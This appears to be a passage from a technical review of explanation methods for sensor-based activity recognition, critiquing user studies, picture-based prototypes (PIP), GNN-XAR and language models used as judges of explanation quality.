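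Five experts rated one explanation for each activity in seven datasets, giving an average of 4.15 out of 5 for whether the sensor signal supported the evidence cited. In a separate blind comparison, five annotators preferred text from the model trained with attribution to text from one trained without it in 82.4 per cent of 250 judgements. A majority preferred the attribution-based text for all 31 moving samples, but for only 13 of the 19 still ones, where there was little to describe.

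The paper includes no test with lay readers, although the teacher's instructions repeatedly require language that a layperson can understand. One of the printed errors shows why such a test is needed. A person opened a door, but the explanation described a twisting trunk and forceful arms that matched "the biomechanics of closing a heavy door". That movement is easy to picture, but it fits opening a door just as well, so a reader cannot use the description to tell the two activities apart.

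### Pictures instead of traces

Ghods and Cook (2022), in *PIP*, used pictures to explain a network's classifications to people who can't read sensor data. Before training, someone draws a small sketch for each activity, such as a figure on a staircase. The network learns prototypes for the activities and how to turn each prototype into a picture. For a new window of sensor data, it displays the pictures with scores for how closely the window matches each one. A prototype near the boundary between walking and climbing stairs can appear as a blend of the two sketches, which hints to the viewer that the model represents the two activities similarly.

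The pictures are part of a purpose-built model, so they are not a new way to display SHAP or Grad-CAM scores. They also provide different information, since a sketch of someone on a staircase shows which activity the window of sensor data resembles, but not which sensor or moment led to the prediction.

Ghods and Cook did set a task with a right answer, asking 35 people, including 10 clinicians, to reproduce the model's prediction from what they saw. The data covered the UCI smartphone activities, car-engine signals and spoken Arabic digits. With the pictures, people were more accurate, responded faster and rated the model as more understandable than with a decision tree or another prototype model.

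This is better evidence than a preference rating, but if participants saw the match scores, they could usually succeed by choosing the picture with the highest one. That would show that they could read the display, which is valuable, but they might still not know how slower steps would affect the label.

The match scores could also mislead people. PIP rescales them for each window, so one picture always gets a perfect score of 1. If the wearer did something that wasn't in the model's training data, such as riding a horse, one of the training activities would still appear to match perfectly.

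### Language models as judges

Because user surveys are expensive and attract careless answers, Fiori and colleagues tested in 2024 whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could replace human raters. They used the DeXAR explanations that people had already rated for MARBLE and the Milan home. Depending on the version of the test, the language model either picked the best of the Grad-CAM, LIME and prototype explanations for each window or scored each one from 1 to 5. The researchers prompted it to judge as a non-expert would and included a criterion based on DeXAR's common-sense rules.

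The language models ranked the methods much as people had. The least clear result was on MARBLE, where GPT-3.5 scored prototypes only 1 per cent higher than LIME. Language models are therefore a promising, cheap way to predict which explanations people will like, although matching people's ranking of three methods is a fairly easy test.

Even if a judge reproduced the survey ratings perfectly, that wouldn't show whether people understood the explanations well enough to predict the model's next label, because the surveys measured only satisfaction. Fiori and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only whether explanations fitted common sense, and they leave understandability and trustworthiness to future work. To show that a judge's scores track comprehension, researchers would need to compare them with people's performance on tasks such as catching wrong labels.

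Using such a judge to choose the wording could worsen over-reliance. The imaginary pill bottle closely fits common-sense knowledge about taking medicines, so the judge might score that explanation above the template's vaguer one. A designer who kept the highest-scoring text would then be choosing explanations that make wrong labels sound right.

A judge that reads only the finished sentence also can't detect distortions introduced earlier. *GNN-XAR* (Fiori, Mor and colleagues, 2025) represents a window of household events as a graph, with arrows that show the order of events. An explanation method scores both the events and the arrows, and a rule-based program turns the important ones into a sentence. The arrows usually got lower scores, so the researchers scaled them up until both groups had the same average. A sentence such as "she opened the fridge and then went to the stove" could therefore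 stress the order of events when it mattered much less to the network than the events themselves. The researchers report better explanations than earlier methods produced, but a language model could rate this sentence as sensible whether or not the order mattered to the network.

*TRACE-TS* gives its judge the harder task of comparing each step of an explanation with the corresponding step in the teacher's version. When the researchers replaced the sensors and links cited in the teacher's text with wrong ones, agreement on the conclusions fell from 76 to 4 per cent. Paraphrasing the text hardly changed agreement. The judge can detect when an explanation cites different evidence from the reference. But two texts that both describe a peak that never occurred would still match, so the measure doesn't verify faithfulness, as the researchers acknowledge.

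The scores also depend on which model is the judge. For the same explanations of the Opportunity data, the score for matching inferences was 16 out of 100 with a Qwen model and 73 with a Llama model. The judges ranked the datasets in a broadly similar order, so their scores may be useful for comparisons, but a single score is weak evidence of how good an explanation is.
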